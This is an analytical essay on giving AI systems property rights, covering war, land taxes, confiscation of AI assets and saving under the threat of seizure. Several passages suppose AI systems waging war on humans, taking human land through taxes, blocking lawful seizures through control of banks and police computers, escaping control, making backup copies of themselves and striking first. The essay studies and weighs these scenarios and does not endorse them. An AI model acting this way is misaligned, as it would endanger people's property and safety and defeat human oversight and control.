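| 50% | 90% | 72% | 8% | AI systems |
| 85% | 90% | 72% | 8% | Neither |

AI systems have the most to gain from fighting when they are much stronger than their share of wealth would suggest. Once they owned more than 80 per cent of everything, even a war they were certain to win would make them poorer, because it would destroy more than humans had left to take. A gradual shift in ownership could therefore protect the remaining human property from violence, if war would be that destructive. It would not protect that property from being taken in ways that destroy nothing.

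### Taxing humans off their land

AI systems that held most of the wealth could take much of the rest legally, through taxes. If they could vote or outspend humans on lobbying, they might press for high taxes on whatever humans mainly owned. Land would be a likely target, since people would probably keep their homes and farms while AI systems bought chips and factories. Many economists already favour taxing land because a tax cannot reduce its supply.

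Suppose the world's wealth is $100 trillion, of which AI systems own 70 per cent, and governments need to raise $1 trillion a year.

| Owner | Land | Other capital | Bill under a 1% tax on all wealth | Bill under a 5% tax on land alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | $2 trillion | $68 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Humans | $18 trillion | $12 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

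Switching to the land tax would triple the humans' bill to 3 per cent of their wealth a year, while AI systems would pay about 0.14 per cent of theirs. The switch alone would widen the growth gap by almost three percentage points. A retired couple with a small income and a house on valuable land might have to sell the house at a price the tax had already lowered.

Assadi's argument offers little protection here. Every landowner would pay the same rate, so no AI system would have to conclude that property in general had become unsafe. In the interview, Filan asked him about partial seizures, though not about land taxes. Assadi agreed that partial seizures could be rational and gave Jefferson's policy as an example, but said he was not calling it just.

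He also expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property. His optimism is about avoiding the worst outcomes. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

Humans could write safeguards into law while they still held most of the votes. A constitution might exempt family homes, or let owners postpone the tax until they sold. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should get political rights, but they suggest that the law could forbid AI systems to invest in political influence. These protections would last only while humans could block their repeal.

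### Confiscating AI assets

Human governments could use taxes in the same way. Salib and Goldstein recognise that a future government might tax AI systems so heavily that their rights became worthless. They are somewhat reassured that immigrants and foreign companies, which cannot vote in many elections, seldom face ruinous taxes. Governments that imposed such taxes would lose the benefits of doing business with them. This reassurance depends on AI systems being able to withhold their work. A government that could seize a system's savings and still make it work would lose much less by doing so.

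Humans might also confiscate AI assets out of fear. Salib and Goldstein describe the Thucydides trap, in which the stronger side attacks because it expects to become the weaker one. Under the growth-gap rule, AI systems that started small would hold less than 1 per cent of all wealth for most of the time they took to reach half. Confiscation would be easiest then, but there would be little to take and little reason for alarm.

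Some assets would stay within a government's reach for longer than others. A registry can change the recorded owner of a warehouse, and a bank can freeze an account, without the AI system's cooperation. A government would find it much harder to seize chips in another country or cryptocurrency protected by a secret key.

Freezing assets might frighten other owners less than taking them, because a government can reverse a freeze. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and most other countries kept holding dollars and euros. That suggests a government could act against one kind of owner without causing a widespread sell-off by other owners.

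Somebody would have to carry out any order to seize AI-owned assets. If AI systems ran the banks, the power grid and the police computers, a human majority could pass a law requiring a seizure and be unable to enforce it. The share of capital that AI systems control therefore matters more here than the share they own. AI systems that owned 2 per cent of the world's capital but managed 90 per cent of it might be able to block a seizure.

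Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by how much power they have. Humans can reliably control the weakest systems, whatever legal rights those systems have, but cannot control the strongest at all. Systems in between might escape or fight back, so trying to confiscate their assets could start the war that property rights were meant to prevent.

Wealth could also make an AI system more powerful by letting it buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to ownership. AI systems might have to keep records of how they used computing power, stay out of the weapons market and improve their own abilities only under human oversight. The fine for a breach would depend on how far the breach helped the system escape control, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Fines would give a system little reason to obey unless it had assets and expected to keep them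 by obeying.

### Saving under threat

The risk of seizure makes saving less attractive. For an owner who plans ahead, a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything has about the same effect as adding five percentage points to the discount rate. The table includes this effect in the savings formula for an AI system with an 8 per cent return, a 2 per cent discount rate and a θ of 1.

| Yearly chance of seizure | Wealth growth until seizure | Chance of avoiding seizure for 50 years |
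|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 100% |
| 2% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | −4% | 0.5% |

At 10 per cent, the system would spend more than its fortune earned. A believable threat of confiscation could therefore stop Patel's savers from accumulating, even if no government took anything.

The threat would also change what AI systems bought. A system that feared a government might avoid warehouses and farmland and instead hold hidden coins, or chips in friendly countries, even if they earned less. It might also spend money on lobbyists, guards and backup copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein warn that if AI systems expect humans to break their promises, attacking first becomes their best strategy. A threat severe enough to stop AI systems saving might therefore also lead them to attack.

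People would respond to fear in the same way. If they came to believe that AI systems would eventually take their capital, they would have a reason to spend it while they could. Suppose this fear added three percentage points to the discount rate of people with a θ of 1, while AI systems felt secure and otherwise saved and earned as people did. The fear alone would make AI systems' wealth grow three percentage points faster than people's, so AI systems would keep gaining share even if they never seized anything.
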